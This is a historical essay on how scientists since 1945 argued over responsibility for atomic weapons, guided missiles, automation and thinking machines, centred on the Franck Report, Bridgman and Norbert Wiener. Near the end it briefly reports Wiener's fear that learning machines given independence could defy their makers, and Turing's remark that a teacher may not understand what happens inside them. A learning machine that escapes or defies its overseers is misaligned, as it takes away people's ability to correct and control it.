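# Scientists' responsibility for autonomous and self-replicating technologies since 1945

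## What scientists claimed responsibility for after the atomic bomb

Since 1945 scientists have disagreed about how responsible they are for what other people do with their discoveries. The argument began among the physicists and chemists who had built the atomic bomb for the United States, and later spread to mathematicians and engineers working on automatic control, biologists who altered living cells, and computer scientists. Some issued public warnings, refused particular work, or asked colleagues to halt it for a time (a moratorium) or give it up for good (relinquishment). Others held that a scientist owes the world only sound results. The disputed technologies were machines that think, machines that act without an operator, and machines or organisms that copy themselves, but people had first made most of the arguments about the bomb.

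### A secret report and a public movement

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was a research centre of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic matters, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton brought this news to Chicago, and a group under James Franck soon formed a committee to study the question, finishing on 11 June.

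In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by explaining why scientists should speak about policy. They claimed no authority on national or international politics, but said events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that nobody else knew about. Earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how their disinterested discoveries were used, but Franck and his colleagues felt they could not, because the danger was far greater than any before it and science could promise no defence. They took responsibility only for telling the government what they knew and what they thought would follow from it, and left the decision to the country's political leaders.

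The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted an arms race. It argued that secrecy would not hold, since British, French and Soviet scientists already understood the basic physics, and that the United States could not corner the world's uranium. A bigger stockpile would not bring safety either, because atomic weapons favour whoever strikes first, and a frightened rival might be tempted to attack. The committee guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

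Based on this forecast, Franck's group advised against an early, unannounced attack on Japan, whether or not an international agreement was possible. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed, so the United States should first show the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, the country would do better to reveal nothing yet and lengthen its lead. The group conceded that if the country waited, the public might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and leaks might start the race anyway. Project officials disliked the document enough to ink out sentences in every copy. A censor also changed the committee's description of the bomb from a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

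The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Private advice had failed, and within weeks some of the scientists began to organise publicly. Staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 30 August. They held that their special knowledge gave them political and social responsibilities beyond those of other citizens in certain spheres. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had just resigned as the laboratory's director, spoke to them on 2 November as "a fellow worrier about the fix we are in", in a speech later published as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. In the Nuclear Museum's *Moral Responsibility of Scientists*, a veteran of Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, recalled that he and his colleagues organised there to make the public see how urgent it was to prevent a repetition.

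Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the Franck Report, extended its reasoning to scientists' duty to the public. In October 1945 he and John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral obligation to warn citizens and policy makers, according to the Nuclear Museum. Before the year ended, Rabinowitch also helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. The local groups also wanted national representation. Drueding (2004) writes in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* that people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington by 31 October to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, though other accounts date its founding to the end of November. It became the Federation of American Scientists in January 1946.

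Historians call the whole effort the scientists' movement, and most of its members were young. Drueding counts six people aged thirty-five or older among the twenty-three delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November. Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and James Conant, who already had influence in government, did not take part.

### Civilian control, and what it cost

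The War Department asked the scientists to keep quiet after Hiroshima, and for about two months they mostly did. On 3 October, it released the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission with sweeping powers. The younger scientists took this to mean military control and permanent wartime secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill alongside Conant and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime organisers of research. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, they argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Both sides cited the danger of misuse but disagreed about whom to trust to prevent it.

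TIME's *The Atomic Age* described scientists who behaved like "the world's guilty men", some of whom talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Most of the work was more routine. According to the American Physical Society, the four main project sites agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week, and President Truman withdrew his support from the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that denied the military control of atomic energy and favoured sharing scientific information about it. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* records that Groves objected to the new bill's weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military.

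Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which the scientists could fairly count as a victory. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the website The President and the Bomb, credits them in particular with arguing that the first bill gave the military too much power. They lost much of what else they wanted. McMahon's first draft had represented their views, but Congress rewrote it during the spring as fear of Soviet spying grew, and opponents portrayed scientists who disliked the changes as possible spies. The final Act replaced the draft's promise to spread information with a category of "restricted data", which was secret until officials chose to release it.

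International control, the aim that mattered most to Franck's committee, failed. The American plan grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a State Department proposal for an international authority over atomic energy. Talks at the United Nations stalled over whether a weapons ban should come before inspection. In January 1948, Peter Kihss reported in the *Bulletin*, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko insisted that atomic weapons be banned and existing bombs destroyed before any treaty on inspection. The British, French and Canadian delegates would not accept a ban without a means of enforcing it. The Nuclear Museum also attributes the breakdown partly to the discovery of Soviet espionage.

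At home the movement shrank. Scientists with left-wing connections began to lose security clearances in 1947, and the House Committee on Un-American Activities cast suspicion for years on Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Drueding finds that the organisations also policed themselves, circulating memos that told members to separate political opinions from scientific facts. In doing so, they gave up much of the responsibility the Los Alamos group had claimed in 1945. By 1950 lack of money and political pressure had nearly ended the movement, though the Federation and the *Bulletin* survived.

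### Bridgman's dissent

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, had never accepted the claim that scientists were responsible. In October 1945 he told a lecture audience that responsibility for the bomb lay with the government and the people, as The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reported. He made his case in *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, which he presented in Boston in December 1946 and the *Bulletin* printed in March 1948.

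Bridgman denied that scientists have any special duty to society for how their results are used. He argued that other people put those results to use, and that society already has the means to regulate them. If society wants someone to oversee the applications of science, it can appoint people to do so. Pressing the job on discoverers would take the time and freedom they need for research, and he thought the demand reflected a wish by the less able to exploit the able. He objected to an obligation that others could impose, but he did act politically as an individual, closing his laboratory in 1939 to visitors from totalitarian states. In a 1950 passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he also wrote that a scientist needs a social philosophy more than the average man does, because he can see things about science and society that others miss. It may also matter that he worked alone,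 unlike the scientists at Los Alamos. The National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024) describes a man with his own machine shop and no interest in large teams.

The issue of the *Bulletin* that carried Bridgman's paper opened with *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), a lecture by the most famous of the bomb's makers. Oppenheimer said in it that "the physicists have known sin", which TIME took as a frank admission of guilt. But his view of scientists' duty was closer to Bridgman's than to the Federation's. He argued that no scientist can judge what his research will finally do for other people, except that sound research will yield knowledge. He would not argue against scientists' taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought the gesture had always been ineffective and always would be, and that at worst it gave them an excuse to meddle in fields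 they knew nothing about. He thought a scientist's true responsibility lay in the integrity of his science and in communicating what he finds.

Oppenheimer's point about foresight is strong for the people who discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but much weaker for Los Alamos, where everyone who knew the purpose of the work knew they were building a bomb. Most later disputes about machines depend on which of these two situations the researcher is in.

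Leys, a philosopher writing in *Physics Today* in March 1952, argued that a scientist who will not serve a warlord usually has to leave his research and take up other work. He compared the scientist to a mechanic, who is not expected to judge where a motorist is going. A mechanic who finds sawn-off shotguns in the car will wonder whether to call the police, but if he calls them, he stops being a mechanic for the time being. Leys had little patience with colleagues who demanded reform and expected to keep their laboratories, their clearances and their chance of a Nobel Prize. In his view, anyone unwilling to give these up should say "I only work here" and take orders. He also argued that a poll of scientists would settle nothing, because most chemists may believe that restricting inquiry is wrong and still be mistaken.

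In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), the mathematician Jacob Bronowski granted Bridgman's main point but still held scientists partly responsible. He wrote that the public and governments bear the larger share, but that scientists had acquiesced and, in groups, had devised weapons that none of them would have undertaken alone. This seems the better answer to Bridgman because it requires no special duty for scientists, only the ordinary responsibility that anyone has for what they help to do.

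### Refusing, advising and taking control

The Federation had staked everything on informing the public and Congress. When that route narrowed, other scientists tried different ones.

Victor Paschkis, a Quaker engineer, founded the Society for Social Responsibility in Science in 1949 to persuade individual scientists to abstain from military work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already publicly refused to help with guided missile work. Scientists could refuse without anyone's permission, and refusal suited a period when they could lose their jobs for political organising. Its weakness is that the work usually goes to somebody else.

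Other scientists preferred to advise governments. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. They and nine co-signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War answered that call in July 1957, meeting in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became a regular channel through which scientists from both blocs could talk privately and take ideas back to their governments. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, did much of the organising. Advisers had to be discreet to keep their access to governments, so the public heard little of what Pugwash did.

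The Vietnam War revived old questions about scientists' responsibility and made discretion look like complicity. The American Nuclear Society's *Our Responsibility* noted that scientists were again asking whether they answered for the ultimate uses of their work, and that some had boycotted a symposium because its sponsor was a laboratory developing biological weapons. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then among the largest university contractors to the Pentagon, students and faculty called a one-day research stoppage for 4 March 1969 and spent the day in talks and debate about the military uses of science. The faculty organisers, who called themselves the Union of Concerned Scientists, wanted research turned from weapons towards environmental and social problems, and they opposed the proposed anti-ballistic missile system. The stoppage denied the Pentagon almost nothing, but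 it made refusal collective and visible, and it raised the question of who sets a university's research agenda with people who had never had to think about it.

Radicals who organised in the same year went further. The American group that became Science for the People held that reforming individual consciences or government committees would not be enough while the military and corporations controlled research. *Science for the People*, published by UBC Press, describes its members as wanting to put science into the hands of ordinary people and rejecting the idea that science is neutral. The British Society for Social Responsibility in Science, also founded in 1969, put these ideas into practice. In Battersea, London, its members helped residents collect data on air pollution that pushed the local council to act, according to *Pubs, Bathtubs, and Labcoats* in the magazine Science for the People.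 The American group's best-known targets were scientists in the Jason programme, who advised the government on defence. Protesters shouted some of them down at conferences. Richard Garwin, a Jason physicist, replied that the protesters were attacking a person's right to do lawful work in his own time.

The sociologist Kelly Moore, in *Disrupting Science* (2008), treats these groups as holding rival views of what a scientist is for. She distinguishes three roles, according to a review by Joe Levinger, a nuclear physicist and Quaker. Paschkis's society saw the scientist as a moral individual. The St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, which the biologist Barry Commoner helped to form during the controversy over fallout from bomb tests, saw the scientist as a supplier of facts from which citizens could draw their own conclusions. Science for the People saw the scientist as an advocate.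 Moore links each role to the politics of its time, such as the anti-communist hearings that pushed scientists from lobbying towards private conscience. She argues more broadly that scientists' own protests, taken together, weakened the authority of science.

The fallout dispute supports her. Physicists could easily measure the radiation, but eminent scientists disagreed in public about whether small doses did harm, and Linus Pauling and Edward Teller debated it fiercely in February 1958. Levinger thinks that such quarrels lost scientists some respect, although they also helped bring about the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. He disagrees with Moore's picture of rivalry in one respect, arguing that the roles complement one another and that Rotblat filled all of them. A scientist can do that over a lifetime, but the roles are harder to combine when a Jason adviser has to choose between keeping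 his clearance and denouncing the project he is advising on.

### Why thinking, acting and copying made the question harder

An atomic bomb does nothing until people decide to use it. Bridgman could place responsibility with the government and the people because they would make that decision, and Franck's committee could hope to bind them by treaty. Three properties of later technologies weaken the assumption that a technology acts only when people decide to use it.

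"Thinking machine" is a postwar term for a computer that does something people had thought required human intelligence, such as playing chess competently. Some of these machines also learn by changing how they choose moves based on past results, so even the programmer may be unable to predict the next move. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, as a driverless car does when it brakes for a pedestrian. A self-replicating system, such as a bacterium, makes working copies of itself that can also replicate.

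The properties need not occur together. A chess program waits for its opponent to move, and a bacterium does not think. But any one of the properties can remove the later human decision on which Bridgman's defence rests. If a learning machine settles on a harmful way of reaching its goal, or an altered microbe escapes down a laboratory drain, no general or president has chosen the result. The last people to make a choice may be those who built the machine or microbe, or let it out. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of the 1980s, addressed the use of computers in decisions about nuclear war, where the two kinds of technology met.

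If a technology can copy itself, people may also be unable to recall it after releasing it. The Franck committee proposed accounting for every pound of uranium mined, which works only if the material does not increase by itself. The committee noticed this difficulty even with the bomb, because a reactor could use the same fissionable material repeatedly to make more of it from thorium. But that process needs a large plant and a staff, which inspectors can find. Fallout is closer to self-replicating technologies. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 unintentionally irradiated the crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, and nobody could call the dust back. But fallout thins out and decays, while a population of living things can grow.

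Objecting to a replicating technology is therefore most useful before its release, and perhaps before the experiment, when there is the least evidence of danger. Molecular biologists faced this problem in 1974, when they called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments that nobody had yet shown to be harmful.

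## Norbert Wiener on missiles and the automatic factory

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the atomic scientists' claim of responsibility to automatic machines. During the war he had worked on anti-aircraft guns rather than on the bomb, and ideas from that work led him to issue two public warnings, one about guided missiles and the other about factories without workers.

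### A machine that predicted a pilot

On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush asking how he could be useful (Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 1994). He settled on the problem of hitting aircraft from the ground. A shell could take twenty seconds to reach a bomber, so a gunner who aimed at the aircraft's current position would miss. If the pilot swerved, a gunner who had assumed the aircraft would fly straight would also miss. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would calculate where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

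The historian Peter Galison explains the method in an interview, Najafi and Galison (2003), *The Ontology of the Enemy*. Radar tracked the aircraft for some tens of seconds while the machine built a statistical description of the aircraft's motion, which it used to estimate the future position. In modern notation, if x(t) is the aircraft's position at time t and a is the shell's flight time, the predictor estimates x(t + a) by a weighted sum of earlier positions, and Wiener's mathematics finds the weights that minimize the average squared error. The weights depend on how strongly positions at different times are correlated, so the machine needs no theory of what the pilot is thinking. It began each run with no data, and a record of one pilot was of little use against another. Galison says that in this sense the machine was learning.

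Through this work Wiener also came to see feedback in both people and machines. A device uses feedback when it measures the result of its action and corrects the next one accordingly, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Wiener treated the pilot and his aircraft as one such device, since a pilot who drifts off course notices and steers back. He analysed the gunner in the same way, including the delay between the gunner deciding to turn the gun and the gun moving. After the war he named the wider study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman.

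In 1943 Wiener and his collaborators defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer can interpret as directed to a goal. By this definition, a homing torpedo pursues a ship just as a helmsman would. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition excluded nothing. He argued that it would give a purpose to a clock that broke down by chance at midnight on New Year's Eve, and to a roulette wheel weighted with lead. Wiener and a colleague accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful but replied that it was passive, whereas a guided missile is active.

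The predictor failed as a weapon. According to Najafi and Galison, officials who saw it found it uncanny, but it never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Army chose a simpler system from Bell Laboratories that it could have sooner, and Wiener's never saw combat. So the predictor had caused no deaths when Wiener began to write about responsibility. He was troubled by what the ideas might lead to.

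### "A Scientist Rebels"

The bombing of Japan shook Wiener badly. In October 1945 he wrote to MIT's president that he meant to leave science altogether. He stayed, but he became careful about whom he helped. In 1946 a researcher on a guided missile project asked him for a copy of a wartime paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised weapons research. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* attributes the request to the Air Force. The *Atlantic Monthly*, which printed Wiener's reply, described the man as working for a great aircraft corporation, and Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* (2006) identifies the company as Boeing.

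Wiener's reply appeared in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). It described the custom that scholars give information to anyone who seriously asks for it. Wiener wrote that the government's policy during and after the war, as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had shown that providing information is not necessarily innocent. In his view, a scientist who helps decide who lives and who dies has to reconsider the custom and limit it.

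Wiener was arguing for a kind of secrecy, but he distinguished it from the Army's. Military agencies had stopped scientists on related projects, and sometimes on the same project, from talking to one another. If this continued in peacetime, he thought, scientists would become totally irresponsible and science would eventually die. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He believed the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it.

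Wiener argued in the letter that, in the present state of civilisation, spreading information about a weapon makes its use practically certain. He wrote that guided missiles could have only one practical use, the indiscriminate killing of foreign civilians, and would give American civilians no protection. The claim about protection was too strong even then, because a guided missile can also shoot down a bomber, the job for which Wiener had designed his predictor. Boeing was developing such a missile in 1946, and the Army put other anti-aircraft missiles around American cities in the 1950s. Wiener could have answered that a country which feels safe behind its defences may be readier to attack, but he did not make that argument in the letter.

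Wiener ended by conceding that his refusal was only a formal protest, since anyone who tried hard enough could get the paper elsewhere. He was glad it was out of print, because the resulting request had given him the chance to raise the moral question. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists", and he was sending the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves if they met a similar request. Bridgman rejected any duty that society might impose on scientists, but he could hardly have objected to this one, because Wiener had imposed it on himself. Bridgman had done much the same when he closed his laboratory to visitors from totalitarian states.

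### Replies from colleagues and from the left

In the same month Wiener withdrew from a computing conference at Harvard because of its military sponsorship. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and the university paid for it together. According to *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), 336 people from universities, companies and government laboratories attended between 7 and 10 January and saw Harvard's Mark I calculator running.

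The *Atlantic*'s editor thought Wiener's indignation was typical of many American scientists who had served during the war. But Steve Heims, in his introduction to a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), writes that most of Wiener's colleagues were offended or embarrassed, and regarded him as an eccentric to be taken seriously only on mathematics. Einstein, who thought Wiener's attitude to the military exemplary, was treated similarly. What scientists did next supports Heims. According to an account reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, they had begun returning to the weapons laboratories by the spring of 1947. General Groves joked that their feet had begun to itch after six months of freedom, and that almost all of them returned to government research "because it was just too exciting".

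Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had worked on radar at MIT during the war, defended military research in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in August 1947. His article, *Military support of American science, a danger?* (Ridenour and Einstein, 1947), appeared with a contribution from Einstein. Wiener's *The Armed Services Are Not Fit Almoners for Education and Science* ran in the same issue. An almoner hands out charity, so Wiener was by now objecting to military funding of education and science as well as to the military's weapons.

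Scientists found military money harder to refuse than weapons work itself. Dissent's *Arms and the Man* later pointed out that they did military work because their laboratories had come to depend on defence funds, not because anyone was bribing them. If large numbers refused, they would have to leave science, since there was not enough civilian research to employ them. Wiener avoided government or corporate funds that might compromise his independence, which was easier for a mathematician than for a scientist who needed a cyclotron. Even so, his salary came from MIT, which was deeply involved in the military funding of science that he condemned.

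The sharpest criticism of Wiener's refusal came in Fenwick (1947), *Pure Science*, two columns in the socialist weekly *Labor Action*. James Fenwick called the refusal honourable and Wiener courageous, but argued that a scientist who suppresses information because the military might use it must suppress everything, since nobody can tell today what will be useful in a future war. He asked why Wiener would object to missiles but tolerate the bombing of whole districts in "normal" war, and why a civilian's life is worth more than that of a civilian in uniform. He also argued that Wiener could not fairly blame soldiers, because scientists had brought nuclear fission to the military's attention and had pushed the research through.

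Fenwick also thought the day of the individual scientist was over, because research now needed money that only big business and the state could supply. During the war, Harvard, MIT and Columbia had together received more than $200 million in research contracts. He therefore called Wiener's protest "a brave but utopian gesture" and argued that only socialism would remove the causes of war.

Fenwick's second question is a little unfair, since Wiener had refused to help bomb defenceless people by any means. The first is much harder to answer, especially given Wiener's own beliefs. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had claimed that real mathematics is harmless because it has no use in war. Wiener called this escapism and said that a mathematician, however innocent his motives, might be as dangerous as an armourer. If so, scientists cannot draw up a list of safe subjects. The best Wiener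 could offer was to keep to fields such as physiology and psychology, which were further from war than most.

Another common objection is that one man's refusal changes nothing, because somebody else will do the work. Wiener's refusal did fail to keep knowledge from missile builders. His classified 1942 report on prediction, quite possibly the paper the Boeing researcher wanted, came out as an ordinary book in 1949, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). He had also recommended Bigelow as chief engineer for the computer the mathematician John von Neumann was building at Princeton, and von Neumann took government money.

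The letter did bring the question to people who had not thought about it. Dyson writes that it made Wiener as famous at fifty-two as he had been as a child prodigy, and he spent much of the rest of his life using that fame to talk about technology. His refusal also led him to leave computing, where most of the money was military, and work on artificial limbs instead. Triclot thinks this political background partly explains why cybernetics and artificial intelligence went separate ways in the mid-1950s. If he is right, the refusal did little harm to the military but deprived computing of one of the few senior people likely to question it from inside, a consequence that Wiener's critics did not mention.

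### The factory without employees

Wiener's second warning was about work, and he said it had occurred to him long before Nagasaki. He set it out in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, in pages since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). A fast computer could take its input from thermometers and photoelectric cells instead of typed numbers, and its output could drive motors instead of a printer. Gauges would measure what the motors had actually done so that the computer could correct them, and the result would be an automatic factory. Wiener thought that building one would take only about as much engineering effort as radar had during the war.

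Wiener argued that no pick-and-shovel labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm in this way, and the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had, but the average person would have nothing left to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He considered automatic machines the economic equivalent of slaves, and anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He did not know whether freeing people from drudgery would be good for them, but he was certain that it would be bad to let the market decide on the basis of the money saved.

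In 1947, the year the missile letter appeared, Wiener also wrote that the creators of cybernetics could not suppress it. The ideas "belong to the age", he argued, and holding back would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. He saw no good use for a guided missile, so he could still refuse to help with one without depriving anyone of a benefit. But an automatic factory might do great good or great harm depending on who owned it, so he wanted the people it threatened to hear about it early. Triclot sees a deeper difficulty in this position. Wiener knew that inventions no longer come from one person working alone, and it is not clear how an inventor can be individually responsible for something that others would soon have invented anyway.

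Wiener had already taken his concerns to the labour movement. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, listened sympathetically but could take the matter no further. He concluded that union officials knew a great deal about wages and shop-floor disputes but were unprepared for larger questions.

Wiener tried again on 13 August 1949, writing to Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers, in a letter since published as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. He told Reuther he would have advised it to build a small, cheap, fast computer and connect it to instruments and machinery. Manufacturers could mass-produce the apparatus and adapt it to different jobs by changing its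 instructions. Wiener had no doubt that it would lead to factories without employees, such as an automatic assembly line for cars. He guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years. If a war forced industry to replace workers who had joined the military, large-scale unemployment might come within two years.

Wiener had turned the company down unconditionally, but he told Reuther that his refusal was not enough because others would soon suggest such an obvious method. He wanted the union to work out a policy. It could enter the business first, help make the machines and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or it could decide to suppress the ideas entirely. Wiener promised to support either course loyally and without payment, even though he had argued in print that suppression was useless. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look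 for an employer with a liberal and honest labour policy, and he admitted that he knew of none honest and strong enough to keep control of the results.

Reuther telegraphed back within days that he was interested and wanted to meet once his union had finished negotiating with Ford. The Wayne State University archives hold correspondence between the two men from 1949 to 1952, according to SNAC's *Wiener, Norbert, 1894-1964*. Triclot reports that they considered a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but never formed it. The union also stayed out of the machine business. Reuther bargained instead for a share of what the machines produced, and in 1955 he got Ford to set up a fund to top up the unemployment pay of workers it laid off. The fund was a gain for his members, but it dealt with the effects of automation and left decisions about automation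 to the company, an outcome Wiener had hoped to avoid.

That same August, Wiener lost a chance to reach a much larger audience. *The New York Times* had asked him to describe the coming machine age. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft, so Wiener wrote a second. The paper then asked him to send the first one again so that it could combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico, had left his copy at MIT, and gave up. The essay sat in MIT's archives until the researcher Anders Fernstedt found it in December 2012, and the *Times* printed extracts the following May.

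In his essay *The Machine Age*, which Markoff excerpts, Wiener proposed as a rough rule that once people can set out every step of a task, they can build a machine to do it. He warned that routine factory workers might not be worth hiring at any wage, and that if employers went on valuing people as they did then, the result would be an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". He also pointed out that a machine does what we ask, not what we ought to have asked. He feared that the more independence we give a machine that learns from experience, the more it could defy us, a concern he developed in a 1960 paper on learning machines.

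In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950, Wiener explained cybernetics without the mathematics. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem a pleasant joke, a forecast that people at the time thought overblown, according to Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*. Newspapers reported it, and the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* of 18 August 1950 opened its story with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will", as reproduced on the website Afflictor.

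Wiener later softened his tone. He called the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. Heims finds the revised edition of 1954 tidier, more philosophical and less blunt. Officials labelled Oppenheimer a security risk that same year, and Heims is not surprised that a publisher would then prefer to say less about the misuse of technology for profit. But Wiener may also have changed his mind for a time. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel noted that in a 1952 paper Wiener saw no great harm in computers, because he believed they would always be severely limited.

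### The official answer

The US government did not publicly treat Wiener as an enemy. In January 1964 President Johnson gave him one of that year's five National Medals of Science, according to JTA's obituary, *Dr. Wiener, World Famous Scientist, Dies at 69; Was Father of Automation*. He died in Stockholm on 18 March that year. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's view of him is less clear. In 2018 a journalist requested the files on him that the Bureau had already prepared for release, and the request ended with the entry "No Responsive Documents", according to Brown (2018), in *Dr. Norbert Wiener (FBI)*. The Bureau may still have kept a file in some other form.

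Four days after Wiener's death, a group of economists, activists and scientists, including Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and what the group called cybernation, the joining of computers to automatic machinery. Much as Wiener had, the group argued that machines would produce more and more with less and less human labour, and that a society in which most people live on wages would be unable to distribute what it made. They went beyond him by proposing a definite remedy, a government guarantee of an adequate income for everyone as a right, whether or not they worked.

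The memorandum appeared when Washington was already worried about unemployment. The rate had been near 3 per cent in 1953 but was close to 7 per cent in 1958 and again in 1961, and many people suspected automation. In August 1964 Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and Walter Reuther. The commission reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It accepted that machines displaced particular workers, sometimes painfully, but blamed the high general unemployment of the previous decade on too little spending across the economy. Even so, it recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find others, so it was closer to the memorandum on remedies than on causes.

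The figures supported the commission. By the time it reported, unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent although automation had not slowed, and Wiener's ten to twenty years had nearly passed. His forecast for wartime had been no more accurate. The Korean War began ten months after he wrote to Reuther, and unemployment fell, though that war took far fewer workers out of the factories than the one he probably had in mind. He had judged fairly well what a computer with sensors and motors could do, but he badly overestimated how quickly firms would pay to install them and allowed too little for the new work that displaced people would find. The low unemployment rate does not refute his comparison with the steam shovel, which concerned the wage that routine labour can command. Wages can fall for people whose skills a machine has copied even when national unemployment is low.

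## Could learning machines escape their makers' control? The dispute of 1946–1966

Wiener expected computers to put people out of work fairly soon. He also came to fear that people might be unable to control a machine that learns. Scientists in Britain had already discussed that possibility in a public dispute that began over a name.

### Electronic brains

On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten gave his presidential address to the British Institution of Radio Engineers. He described ENIAC, an electronic calculator that the US Army had unveiled in February, and predicted an "electronic brain" that would do some of the work of the human one. Newspapers liked the phrase, but some people working on computers did not. A week later the physicist Douglas Hartree complained in *The Times* that these machines do only what their operators instruct them to do (Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful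 Thought Experiment*). In a 1949 book Hartree supported this view by quoting Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine "has no pretensions to originate anything".

The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, disagreed with Hartree. He thought future machines would learn more than people told them. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by their teachers.

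Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, objected on different grounds. In a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, printed as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949), he said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He granted that an engineer might build a mechanical tortoise that shrank from cold and loud noises and fooled an onlooker, but he thought a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He also noted that nerve impulses are chemical as well as electrical.

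*The Times* reported the lecture the next day and printed Turing's answer on 11 June. Turing saw no reason why a computer should not enter any field of human thought and eventually compete on equal terms. He did not think even sonnets could be excluded, although he said a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine.

A Catholic priest objected in a letter to *The Times* on 14 June, as did the *British Medical Journal* in an editorial published alongside Jefferson's text on 25 June. Both invoked *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which a people have destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and rule them. Gonçalves reports that both also urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. This was close to a call for relinquishment, at a time when Britain had only a couple of working computers.

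Turing and Jefferson met that autumn at two seminars in Manchester. The minutes of the October meeting, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record Turing saying that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason. He developed the point in his 1950 paper proposing the imitation game, now called the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote there that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it.

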